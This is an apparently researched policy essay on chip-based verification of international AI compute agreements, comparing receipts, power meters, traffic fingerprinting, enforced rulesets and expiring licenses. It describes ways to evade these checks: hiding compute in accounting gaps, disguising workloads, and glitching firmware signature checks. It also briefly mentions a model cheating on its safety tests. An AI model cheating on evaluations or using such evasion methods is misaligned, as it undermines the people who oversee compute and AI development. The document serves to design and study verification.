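If the receipts account for 98% of this, the missing 2% is about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the work of 2,000 chips running unobserved for the whole month. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per model, one month's gap is too small to hide a violation, but the gaps from two such months total 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the limit.

Receipts that account for 98% of capacity would therefore be inadequate here after two months. The gap in FLOP has to stay small compared with the limit, and it grows with the number of chips and the length of time. Over a year at the same capacity, the receipts would have to account for more than 99.6% of it to keep the total gap below 10²⁵ FLOP. The problem is milder with a higher limit. A former US reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the same 2% gap would take about 19 months to reach that level. The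 controls on outside data are also important because they would help stop a cheater from carrying a half-trained model from one month to the next.

"Capacity" also needs a definition. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers. If capacity is calculated for 16-bit numbers, a cheater using 8-bit numbers could perform twice as many operations as expected in 2% of the machine's time. In the example, the cheater would exceed the limit in one month, unless the agreement counts operations with shorter numbers differently.

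It would be convenient if verifiers could avoid on-chip devices and just measure the electricity. A power meter outside the chip is hard to fool and easy to add to existing data centers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much this would achieve against an operator who is trying to cheat. Their answer is the largest amount of hidden work that the meter could not rule out, β, as a share of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of work:

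β = the smaller of [h(a − b) + e]/c and γ(1 − h).

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, a and b are the most and least energy that one declared operation might use, and c is the least energy that a hidden operation might use. The uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, per unit of capacity, is e, and γ is how many times faster the hidden work's number format runs. The cheater does the declared work with as little energy as possible, while the verifier has to allow for the most it might use, and the difference can power hidden work. The other term limits hidden work to what fits in the remaining time. If the declared work uses half the capacity and the hidden work runs twice as fast, there is time to hide as many operations as the chip could do in a full month at the declared work's speed.

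With measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found β = 1.16 in the worst case, so the meter could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity. A real cheater might not reach this upper bound, but they also found a schedule that hides work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity. When they gave the verifier the most help, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, β fell to 0.059. In the illustrative data center, even this leaves room for 1.5 × 10²⁵ hidden FLOP a month, which is over the limit. These results also assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

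Power readings are therefore more useful as a cross-check on a guarantee processor than as a substitute for one. This matters for existing work on flexHEGs because Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that relies on detailed power measurements. Signals other than total energy may also be useful. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 can confirm that the chip is doing the kind of work its operator declared.

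Another approach is to watch the data center's connections to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that takes a fingerprint of all the traffic. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks records at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where a check can show whether it came from the declared work. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one with probability

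1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a cheater falsifies 0.1% of records, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detection, however much traffic there is. If the cheater falsifies only one record in a million, the same chance of detection takes about 3.2 million checks. This difference may matter if the cheater wants to smuggle out one file of weights among months of ordinary traffic.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters let the operator see every fingerprint sent to the verifier and confirm that nothing else is sent. The design is so far a specification, and it depends on physical monitoring of the site to prevent other connections. It aims to stop the results of a hidden job from getting out, but does not stop the job from running. To check a promise never to train a model above some size, it would have to work alongside compute accounting.

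Some chips need less scrutiny. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement can set its threshold as a total in FLOP or as a speed in FLOP per second. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could be exempt from detailed reporting if they prove that their chips are in small clusters with little external bandwidth. Verifiers would then have fewer sites to account for, but the exemption would require deciding how small a cluster must be to qualify.

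### What a chip cannot check

A chip cannot check some promises, because it cannot tell what a computation is for or who ultimately benefits from the result. Verifying a promise not to use AI for offensive cyber operations, for example, would require other evidence, such as intelligence or inspections. States could instead replace it with a cruder promise that a chip can check, such as not running models above a certain size outside approved data centers.

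A developer could also get around limits on individual models by combining several models that each stay under the limit into a system that exceeds it. In a mixture of experts, for example, each of several networks handles the inputs it is best at. The networks barely need to communicate, so a chip training one of them cannot easily detect that the network is part of a larger system. Petrie and colleagues would lower the limits to compensate, because they expect a system made of smaller parts to be less capable. They also suggest asking developers to report basic facts about their training runs, so that a regulator could look for many similar runs happening at once.

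Cheaters could also get past checks that try to recognize forbidden work from its general pattern, such as memory use or traffic between chips, by disguising their work and trying again until it passes. This would be much harder if they did not know how the check worked, but rival states are unlikely to accept a device with secret software. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the chips could keep their logs, so that a better check, installed later, could search them for violations the old one had missed. The threat of later discovery might deter a state that wants to cheat quietly, but it would do little against a state that expects to have won by then.

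## Choosing between proof, enforced rules and operating licenses

Once a guarantee processor can check compliance with a promise, negotiators must decide what it should do with the result. It can report the result and leave the response to governments, block work that would break the promise, or stop the chip until someone renews its permission to run. Negotiators must also decide which chips to fit with the device.

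*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares agreements by which AI chips they cover and what those chips do. A targeted deployment covers a chosen subset, such as chips exported to a risky country or those in the data centers that train the largest models. A comprehensive deployment covers all new data-center AI chips. In both, the chips can either just prove what they did or also enforce limits. Enforcement through a ruleset is more predictable because the rules bind every user equally, while discretionary enforcement lets an authority restrict particular devices for its own reasons.

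Enforcing rules takes better hardware than proving compliance. If a state only wants proof, it can manage with a casing that shows signs of tampering, because a rival that fears discovery could not secretly open many devices. A state that relies on chips to refuse forbidden work also has to worry about a rival that tampers openly. Petrie and Aarne therefore require that tampering make these chips useless, a feature that is otherwise optional.

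### What a targeted deployment misses

Aarne and Petrie think that enforcing safety rules in only a few data centers generally adds little to requiring proof of compliance there, because a state prepared to break a rule openly could move the work to ordinary chips. Targeted proof can also fail, because a secret data center could train a forbidden model while every known one proved its compliance.

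A secret site could be large. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can detect most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips) by their cooling equipment. But if a state deliberately conceals a site, outsiders cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, roughly the speed of an H100, 10,000 chips running continuously would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days, and 100,000 chips would do so in about 12 days.

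A comprehensive deployment reduces this gap as new chips replace old ones, but the old chips still exist. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty built around the United States and China, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A state could fit flexHEGs to 95% of its chips and still have enough chips without them to break a limit.

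### What each setting asks of a state

In a verification-only agreement, owners can run anything they like, and the chips supply evidence. This is the least demanding option for a state. It knows what it is proving and can refuse a demand it considers illegitimate. If it catches its rival cheating, it can drop its own limits at once. Verification alone is probably best for large states that want the agreement to last and would suffer if it ended.

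It fails when one side stops sending receipts and accepts the consequences. Both sides would then have large stocks of unrestricted chips they could immediately use for the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own draft, which lets existing chips keep running under inspection. A state that openly quit might be able to build the banned system quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if everyone had dismantled their chips and chip factories.

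A state can also make a binding commitment by locking its chips to a rule for a fixed period. It cannot undo the lock during that time, and the chips can prove to others that the lock is in place. Petrie and colleagues describe this as a middle path, because each state can commit in return for the other's commitment without giving an outside body the power to make rules. It is difficult to program chips to commit only if the rival's chips do. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the two sides instead take turns locking some of their chips, so that neither risks much by going first.

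The owner cannot undo a commitment until the lock expires, even if it learns that the rule was a mistake or that its rival is cheating on undeclared chips. Commitments therefore suit short pauses better than permanent limits. States can agree to renew them well before they expire, so that if one side misses the renewal date, the other finds out while the old lock still holds.

In a ruleset agreement, chips block any workload that breaks the jointly approved rules, and the rules change only when the approvers (the states whose signatures count) agree. This setting is most useful when a powerful state wants to make a lasting promise to weaker ones. The powerful state could not abandon the agreement suddenly, and if it left gradually by manufacturing chips without the device, the others would have time to react. The rules would also hold on stolen chips, so states might have less need to track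 who owns each one, though Aarne and Petrie still expect some tracking and inspection.

Under enforced rules, a state can no longer loosen the restrictions on its own chips. Its engineers also have to write the rules as a program that can assess computations nobody yet fully understands. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which the rules ban the most dangerous training outright, and states share verifiable test results for other powerful models.

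The main worry about enforced rules is that one state could secretly discover a flaw that lets it free its own chips from them. If that state can also block changes to the rules by withholding its signature, every other state stays bound while it races ahead. Under a verification-only agreement, the others could respond as soon as they noticed.

The last setting is the operating license, a signed permission that expires. When it runs out, the chip stops or performs only a basic set of safe tasks. The license must expire because owners control which messages reach their chips and could block a command to stop. Blocking messages would only prevent renewal, so the license would still run out.

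Licenses can depend on facts that no chip can observe, such as the result of an inspection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an issuer could renew them only after auditors have received evidence of compliance. New firmware on existing chips might be enough for this, so licensing could arrive sooner than a full flexHEG, but it would be less secure. For example, an attacker with physical access might disturb the chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature, to make it accept fake firmware.

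Four of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares include some kind of kill switch. But licenses are the most demanding setting for a state, since someone else could shut down its computers for any reason. Designers can spread this power among several governments. If a license from any one of them is enough, a chip stops only when they all refuse, but if every government has to sign, each can stop it alone. Rivals face a dilemma because any arrangement that protects a state from arbitrary shutdown by its rival also protects it from shutdown after it cheats.

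### Malicious use, loss of control and military AI

Proof of compliance works when the chips' owner has something to lose by not providing it. A terrorist group with smuggled chips has little to fear from sanctions or lost sales, so it has no reason to provide proof. Requiring proof can still deter a legitimate buyer from reselling chips, because the authorities will notice a sale if the buyer has to show every month where the chips are. But if a terrorist group does get chips that only support verification, they will work as well for the group as they did for the buyer.

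Enforced rules can still restrict a chip that falls into the wrong hands, so for this problem, enforcement on all new data-center chips has a clear advantage over proof. The chip might not run when it is too far from a trusted landmark, might stop when its license expires, or might run only approved models with their safeguards on. Aarne and Petrie also think a fairly simple detector on the guarantee processor might block some kinds of dangerous biological data. A group could still use ordinary consumer chips for small jobs.

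Proof is more useful against loss of control, in which developers can no longer stop or correct an AI system. The developers of the most powerful systems are large organizations that governments can find and punish. They may all want to be careful, but each is tempted to cut corners in case the others do. States could agree, for instance, that every developer must use a minimum amount of computation to supervise its deployed models. Each developer could choose its own method of supervision and use its chips to prove that it had met the minimum.

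Proof could also make a government's warnings to its rivals more credible. If a model tried to cheat on its safety tests and the government reported it, rivals might suspect a trick to slow them down. Signed records of the incident would make the report harder to dismiss. Even a small number of flexHEG chips would help reduce the risk of losing control of AI, since states could reserve them for testing finished models.

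The gap left by secret data centers matters more here. Aarne and Petrie suggest checking that every publicly available model matches a reported training run. They also expect that, as costs rise, companies will be reluctant to train expensive models that they can never release. This offers some reassurance about companies, although a company might still find a secret model valuable for its own research. It doesn't apply to government or military projects, which don't need customers.

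In military AI, states might want to show each other that their drones need human approval before an attack. But a chip can hardly tell whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. Each side would also have to show that the chip controls the weapon, and that nobody could replace the chip with an unrestricted one when war broke out. A state can stop providing proof at any moment, including the first day of a war. Enforced rules could give some assurance about what a weapon will do later, but Aarne and Petrie describe the idea as quite speculative.

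Proof is easier at fixed facilities. For example, a biology laboratory could prove that it uses its chips for ordinary analysis and not to train powerful models on dangerous data. This would offer little assurance unless the laboratory also prevented anyone from taking the data elsewhere.

### Balance of power or sovereignty

Even if an agreement solved all of these problems, states might still fear that a rival's lead in AI would become permanent, because better AI could speed up AI research and widen the lead further. A state that expected this might rush its own development or even attack while it still could. Aarne and Petrie consider two kinds of guarantee that could calm such fears. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader keep its lead but commits it not to threaten other states' security, in particular by undermining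 their nuclear deterrents.

The simplest balance-of-power guarantee is a cap on inputs, such as the FLOP used to train a model. The chips could verify or enforce this relatively easily, but equal caps would not guarantee equal progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of a one-year agreement would be as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The state with more chips might improve its algorithms faster, because it could run more AI research assistants.

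States could limit this advantage by capping each other's total data-center chips, and supply-chain tracking would be enough to verify the cap without flexHEGs. They could instead cap what models can do, as measured by tests. That would address the worry more directly, but the tests would have to work even when developers want their models to look weak.

The leader could also share its models. Without special hardware, it would have to either hand over the weights, which the recipient could copy, alter or pass on, or offer a remote service, which the leader could monitor and cut off. Controlled deployment avoids both problems by running the model only on approved flexHEG devices with its safeguards fixed. The recipient can use the model privately, and the leader can't take it back.

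The leader could offer access to its models in exchange for the other side's restraint or for money. Aarne and Petrie considered having the chips enforce the exchange by blocking deployment of a new model until others had received it, but this is hard without a trusted third party. They think states would more likely use ordinary diplomatic pressure. A lagging state would receive a model but not the knowledge to build the next one, so it would depend on the leader to keep sharing. A state with more chips could also run more copies of the same model.

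States that don't trust each other to share could instead hold vetoes. Each bloc might be able to withhold operating licenses from many of the other's AI chips. A narrower and technically harder version would cover only the largest new training runs. The veto is meant to give the lagging state enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share, and Aarne and Petrie expect states to use it rarely. They also suggest that sharing or vetoes could eventually lead to a joint international project for all frontier AI, with flexHEGs used to verify that nobody was building a rival system elsewhere.

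A sovereignty guarantee requires much less of the leader. The leader might promise not to develop highly advanced missile defenses, which could leave another state unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States have restricted such defenses before, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, without any special chips. Technologies that nobody has thought of yet are a harder problem, because verifying that a rival is not developing one might require monitoring its whole research system. Aarne and Petrie think this may be more feasible than it sounds if AI systems on flexHEG chips eventually do most research, but it would still be very intrusive.

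A promise about nuclear deterrents also does little for states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. The leader could extend the guarantee by promising not to deploy powerful non-nuclear offensive weapons. States might support this by training autonomous weapons to refuse offensive missions and verifying that training. This is among the most speculative ideas in the report, and it isn't clear which strikes on an enemy's territory would count as defensive.

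Leading states would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, since they would keep most of the benefits of their lead. Lagging states have good reason to insist on a balance of power. If they accept a sovereignty guarantee and a threatening new technology appears later, they may be too far behind to respond. Their leverage is greatest early on, while their economic and military strength still counts. But chips can verify a cap on inputs fairly well and can barely verify a sovereignty guarantee. Unless that changes, a leader may have to give up more of its lead to make a promise that its rivals believe.

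### A suspected breach under each setting

Two hypothetical blocs, A and B, agree that for one year neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This limit is illustrative. *How to Catch a GPU* lists proposed bans that start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest, a draft by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit a training run like that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

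Each bloc has a million flexHEG chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. On day 200, B reports that a fire has destroyed 40,000 of its chips. The chips' receipts are in order up to that day, but A suspects that B has moved them to a secret site. If so, they could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, and a new training run would pass the limit on day 229.

With verification only, A knows that B's other 960,000 chips have followed the rules so far, but not what the missing ones are doing. Nothing on the missing chips would stop them from crossing the limit. A can ask to inspect the burned building, have its intelligence agencies look for a new site, or threaten sanctions. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the response to a violation would begin with diplomatic and economic pressure and could escalate to disrupting the project. A can also lift its own limits that same day, but if the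 fire was real, A would wreck the agreement needlessly.

**Binding commitments.** Suppose each bloc locks its chips for 120 days at a time and renews each lock 30 days before it expires. On day 200, the current locks run until day 240. If the casings hold, the missing chips can't pass the limit before then, but they could train up to it and continue as soon as the lock expires. A therefore has 40 days to investigate instead of 29. But A's chips are also locked until day 240, and on day 210 A has to decide whether to renew, perhaps before it knows what happened. A single year-long lock would have kept the missing chips from crossing the limit all year. It would also have held A to the limit for another 165 days, even if A discovered that B was training a larger model on other chips.

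Under a ruleset, the missing chips stay within the limit wherever they are, for as long as the rules last. A has less reason to hurry, if it trusts the casings. Its main worry is that B took the chips to learn how to defeat the device, and might then free many more chips from the rules. A can do less about this than under the other settings, because it can't loosen the rules on its own chips without B's signature, and B can veto any tighter rule A proposes. A could fall back on ordinary chips, if it has enough.

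**Operating licenses.** Suppose every chip needs a new license every 30 days, signed by both blocs, and the last renewal was on day 190. A refuses to renew the missing chips' licenses, so they stop on day 220, having performed at most 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they had disappeared just after a renewal, they could have run for the full 30 days and reached 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly over the limit. The license period therefore has to be shorter than the time the largest plausible batch of missing chips would need to reach the limit. With weekly licenses, these 40,000 chips could perform at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

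If the fire was real, B loses nothing when A refuses to license the burned chips. This makes licenses a good answer to what Aarne and Petrie call the missing chips problem, in which a state hides chips and claims to have lost them. But A could also refuse to license B's other 960,000 chips, and B could refuse to license A's. A dispute over one fire could then shut down most of the AI computing in both blocs. The blocs could prevent this by making either signature sufficient, but then B could license the missing chips itself. A might never find out, since Petrie and colleagues say it is technically harder to prove that nobody has issued a license than to prove that somebody has.

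For this case, the best arrangement is probably to use receipts for most chips and require short-term, jointly signed licenses only for chips that their owner reports missing. A could then stop the suspicious chips without gaining power over the rest. The device would need to switch a chip from receipts to licenses when the chip stopped reporting, and both blocs would have to agree in advance on how long a chip could go without reporting.

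All of this assumes that B uses chips A knows about. If B had trained the model on 40,000 ordinary chips at a hidden site, no receipts would have gone missing on day 200, and A would have had no reason to suspect anything.

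## Deciding who may change the rules and how fast

The two blocs in the last example kept their limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for a year. Over that year the limit would in effect have become looser, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. States can make the limit adjustable, but then each has to ask who could change it and in which direction.

### How fast a fixed limit loosens

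If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years a limit of L FLOP permits a model that would have taken L × gᵗ FLOP when the agreement began. How long a fixed limit stays useful therefore depends mostly on g, and the main published estimates of g range from about 3 to 60.

The most commonly cited figure, 3, comes from a 2024 study of data from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer data and a different method. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and assumed that

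C = k log F + b,

where F is the computation used in training and b measures the quality of everything else, such as algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. They then found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. With k at 0.168, the computation needed for a given score falls by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. The result is very sensitive to k. One generation of Meta's models gives a figure of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

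*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stage that makes a raw model more useful. For each level of ability, the analysis tracks the models that reached it with the least computation so far. The median rate across levels is 16× per year, and an average with subjective weights is 60×. The author expects about 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

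At the other end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate of 3.22, based on the falling price of running openly available models. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The table shows how four of these rates would affect a fixed limit.

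| Yearly fall in computation needed | Limit looser after 3 months | After 9 months | Time until 10 times looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 times | 2.3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.6 times | 3.8 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 2.0 times | 8 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 times | 22 times | 7 months |

The higher rates may overstate what would happen under an agreement. They describe how quickly developers match a level of ability that someone has already reached, and some of that speed may come from learning from larger models, which a limit would prevent anyone from training. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that AI systems might take over much of the research behind these gains, which would make the gains come faster.

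Aarne and Petrie are less worried about outdated limits. They argue that better algorithms also help whoever has the most computation, so the best-equipped developers will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. An agreement would then only need to govern the frontier as it moves. This argument is reasonable when the concern is terrorists or small companies catching up, but it doesn't help if the limit is meant to stop anyone from reaching a dangerous level of ability, since the limit also binds the developers who are supposed to stay ahead. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the approvers would have to cut a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ within a year to keep everyone below that level.

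### Who signs an update

In a verification-only agreement, the limit is in the treaty and the chips only report, so diplomats decide whether to change the limit. Petrie and Aarne think owners could install new firmware whenever they like under such an agreement, because each signed statement shows which version produced it. In a ruleset agreement, the limit is stored on the chips, so changing it requires an update that the chips will accept.

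To check an update, the guarantee processor computes the fingerprint of the new firmware and checks each signature against a stored list of public keys. It ignores unknown signers, counts each signer once, and installs the update if it finds at least k valid signatures out of a possible n. In the basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie recommend, k equals n, so every approver has to sign every change. The approvers are a few major states or blocs, and the manufacturer puts their keys into the guarantee processor during assembly.

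Requiring unanimity reassures a state that its rivals can't impose a rule on it or loosen one that protects it. But it also means that a new restriction can't pass until the approver least worried about the risk agrees. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them is not very worried, and agreement takes longer. Smaller states would have little reason to join a system run by a few powers, so Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a group of them act together as one approver.

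A bloc that wants a looser limit can also get one without anyone else's agreement, by refusing to sign a tighter one. As the table above shows, at a rate of 6 the limit loosens by more than half every three months. Unanimity therefore protects the number the states agreed on, but may not preserve the level of safety it was meant to provide.

Approvers could reduce this advantage by making small changes easier than large ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole firmware might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a setting within an agreed range. For example, all the approvers might agree on a range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP for the limit and let a majority move it within that range. If the limit started at the top, the range would last 25 months at a rate of 3, or 7 months at a rate of 60, before the approvers needed a new unanimous deal. They would probably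 bargain hard over the range, because a lower limit hurts a state whose strength is its number of chips more than one whose strength is its algorithms.

They could also write the decline into the rule, so that the limit falls by a fixed factor every quarter unless they agree otherwise. Then the bloc that wants a looser limit would have to ask for signatures. Choosing the factor is difficult because progress may not be smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to a single switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If future gains also arrive in jumps, a steady schedule would be too strict in most years and too lax after a breakthrough.

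### Votes and vetoes

The main alternative to unanimity is to require k of n votes for an update, and some members may have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie think even a few large companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

Voting makes it easier to respond to new risks, but it lets a coalition write rules against one member. The coalition might slow down a type of chip that only one state uses, or press the leading AI developer to share its technology. Major states would therefore want enough votes to block an update alone. A member with m votes can do this only if the other n − m votes fall short of k, which means it needs at least

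m = n − k + 1.

If there are n votes and an update needs k to pass, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes, one more than the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. Suppose there are ten votes and an update needs seven. Three large blocs have three votes each, and a group of smaller states has one. Aarne and Petrie's formula would give each large bloc a veto. But if one bloc objects, the other two and the smaller states still have seven votes, so the update passes. A bloc would need four votes to stop it.

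Raising the requirement to eight votes would give each of the three blocs a veto, but the smaller states' vote could then never change a result. The three blocs have nine votes without it, and any two blocs have only seven with it. Negotiators who want to give smaller states a voice should check whether their votes can ever be decisive.

Some states might still accept being outvoted. Aarne and Petrie note that giving a supermajority power over a single member could help prevent any one state from becoming too dominant. This might appeal to a state that doesn't know whether it will be the leader or will be trying to restrain the leader. Such agreements are probably easier to reach early, while the leader is still unknown.

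Updates could also change the list of approvers, as Dalrymple wanted. But if any seven of ten members can pass an update, they can remove the other three. The approvers could require unanimity for changes to the voting system, but then a member that cheats could veto its own expulsion.

### Making chips accept new rules

A signed update has no effect until it is installed, and a chip's owner has little reason to install a stricter rule. Aarne and Petrie therefore want each firmware version to expire after a period measured by a clock on the device. Early versions might last only a month, so engineers could correct mistakes quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI started to develop so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

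A seemingly gentler option is to let owners update voluntarily and punish those whose chips can't prove that they run the latest version. An owner could get around this by installing the update, proving it, and then going back to the old firmware. Rollback protection prevents this by making the chip reject any version older than one it has already run. But a state could then quietly delay its own updates until its rivals had installed theirs and couldn't go back. It would be the only one still able to do what the new rule prohibits.

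Petrie and Aarne describe using operating licenses to force firmware updates. Each license would specify the oldest firmware version that may still run, and a chip with an older version would stop working. Licenses can reach the chip by any channel, so this also works in data centers with no internet connection. Such a data center could receive them through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that no secrets leave by the same route. If a license expires after a set number of operating cycles instead of a set time, the owner could leave the chip switched off and save the license to use later under the old rules.

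A chip can keep running under an old rule until its current license or firmware expires. If approvers spend six months negotiating a lower limit and chips then have up to three months to comply, the old limit can last nine months. If the limit effectively loosens sixfold a year, it is by then 3.8 times looser than when the talks began. Shorter license and firmware lifetimes reduce this delay, but they give operators more work and approvers less time to settle a dispute before the chips stop.

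### Three blocs and an expiring rule

Suppose blocs A, B and C have a ruleset agreement in which every new rule needs all three signatures. The current firmware limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP and expires on 31 March. If the blocs can't agree on new firmware by that date, every flexHEG chip locks, including chips that have nothing to do with the dispute. To avoid this, Aarne and Petrie propose letting some number of approvers extend the old firmware. The blocs have to decide how many signatures an extension should need.

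If one signature is enough, any bloc can keep the chips running, so nobody can threaten a shutdown. But suppose all three blocs sign new firmware in March that halves the limit. C could also secretly sign an extension of the old firmware and use it in a few of its data centers. The chips there cannot detect that newer firmware exists, so they would go on training models twice as large as A and B can. If the blocs kept lowering the limit to match a rate of 6, C's secret chips would have a sixfold advantage after a year. C might not need secrecy, since it could openly refuse to sign the new firmware and keep extending the old one at no loss.

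If an extension needs two signatures, C can't do this alone, but it could with B. Together they could also refuse to extend A's firmware unless A met their demands. B and C could keep their own chips running by signing an extension and keeping it from A. They would have to guard the file well, because it would also work on A's chips.

If all three must sign, no bloc can be left out of an extension. But any one of them can lock every chip by refusing to sign, and could use this threat to extract concessions. Its own chips would stop too, so the threat is only believable if it can bear the loss better than the others, perhaps because it has many ordinary chips or has covertly freed its flexHEG chips from the rules.

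| Signatures needed to extend | Blocs that must collude to extend secretly | Blocs that must refuse to force a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

If an extension needs e signatures out of n, any e approvers can extend in secret and any n − e + 1 can force a shutdown. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a given n, making one abuse harder makes the other easier. Making both harder requires more approvers. With five approvers and three signatures required, either abuse takes three colluders. But if the agreement still required unanimity for new rules, they would need five signatures instead of three.

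Aarne and Petrie suggest two remedies for secret extensions. The first is for chips to prove remotely which firmware they run, with rollback protection to prevent a return to an older version. This would expose C's trick on any chip that C admits to having, but C could claim that the chips were lost in transit. The second is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two versions for the same period. This would work only if no copy of the key existed elsewhere, and they leave the details to further research.

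Another response is to accept the shutdown. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, development should arguably stop when a major power withdraws its consent. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more practical if the expiry affected only chips used for research and development, while chips running existing models, especially in critical systems, continued under a fallback rule. For three blocs, the most workable arrangement is probably to require two signatures for an extension and to make the fallback generous enough that a locked-out bloc could refuse unreasonable demands.

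### Fallback rules and limits on future rules

A baseline ruleset would serve as a fallback, permitting a minimum of computation that no later update could take away. Petrie and colleagues describe two forms it could take. A chip might run anything if it could confirm that it was in a small cluster whose connection to the outside world was too slow for anyone to combine many such clusters into a large one. Authorities might also permanently approve particular jobs as safe, such as running a certain model with its safeguards on, or a common scientific simulation.

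If the baseline covered most ordinary uses, the blocs in the example might not need extensions. States might also accept majority voting more readily, since a state that disliked a new rule could let its firmware expire and use the baseline. Major powers would still be unlikely to accept majority voting if relying on the baseline shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

If nobody can revoke the baseline, the approvers can't close a loophole in it without the owners' cooperation. The baseline also goes out of date, like any other fixed limit. Suppose it allows clusters of 100 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Such a cluster can perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, far below a limit of 10²⁶. But if algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the same cluster could do as much in a year as about 10²⁶ FLOP does today after two years of progress. If they become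 three times as efficient each year, this would take a little over three years. Permanently approving a model has a similar risk, since people may discover what it can do long after its release.

States would also find it easier to accept majority votes if the rules could limit future rules, for example by banning any that single out one state. Nobody knows how to write such a ban precisely enough for a chip to apply it, and the same is true of the limits Dalrymple originally wanted.

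One much simpler limit is a ratchet, which allows rules to become more permissive but never stricter. It needs no special code. If owners can decide whether to install each update, they will install those that give them more freedom and ignore the rest. Owners then never have to worry that a future update will add surveillance or a shutdown switch.

Under a ratchet, nobody can tighten a limit that has become too loose or force owners to fix a security flaw, so this design only makes sense if the first rules are very strict. In Aarne and Petrie's scenario, a serious AI accident convinces governments of the danger but leaves them unsure how great it is. The governments pause advanced AI research, and new chips block every large job except those on an approved list. At first the chips go only to data centers that run approved models. As governments learn more, they add exceptions, and research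 can gradually move to the new chips. But better algorithms could eventually make jobs below the original threshold dangerous, and the ratchet would prevent governments from lowering the threshold.

A ratchet protects a chip's owner best against future rules and protects the owner's rivals least against future technology. Forced updates do the opposite. States could combine the two by letting approvers tighten a few agreed numbers, such as the training limit, while banning any update that adds a new kind of control. But the chips would need a precise definition of a "new kind of control", which is the same problem again.

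### Abuse of rule-making power

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could exert great power over the use of the chips with very little effort. A government wouldn't have to inspect data centers or take anyone to court, because the chips would block any work that broke the rules.

They and Aarne propose several safeguards. Multiple major states would have to approve each rule, so that no single government could use the system for its own political ends. The baseline rules would always allow small-scale computing, and enforcement would apply only to specialized AI chips, not to phones or personal computers. States could also write into their laws or constitutions that the system may only address threats to international security. If the chips only verified compliance, owners could still refuse an illegal demand.

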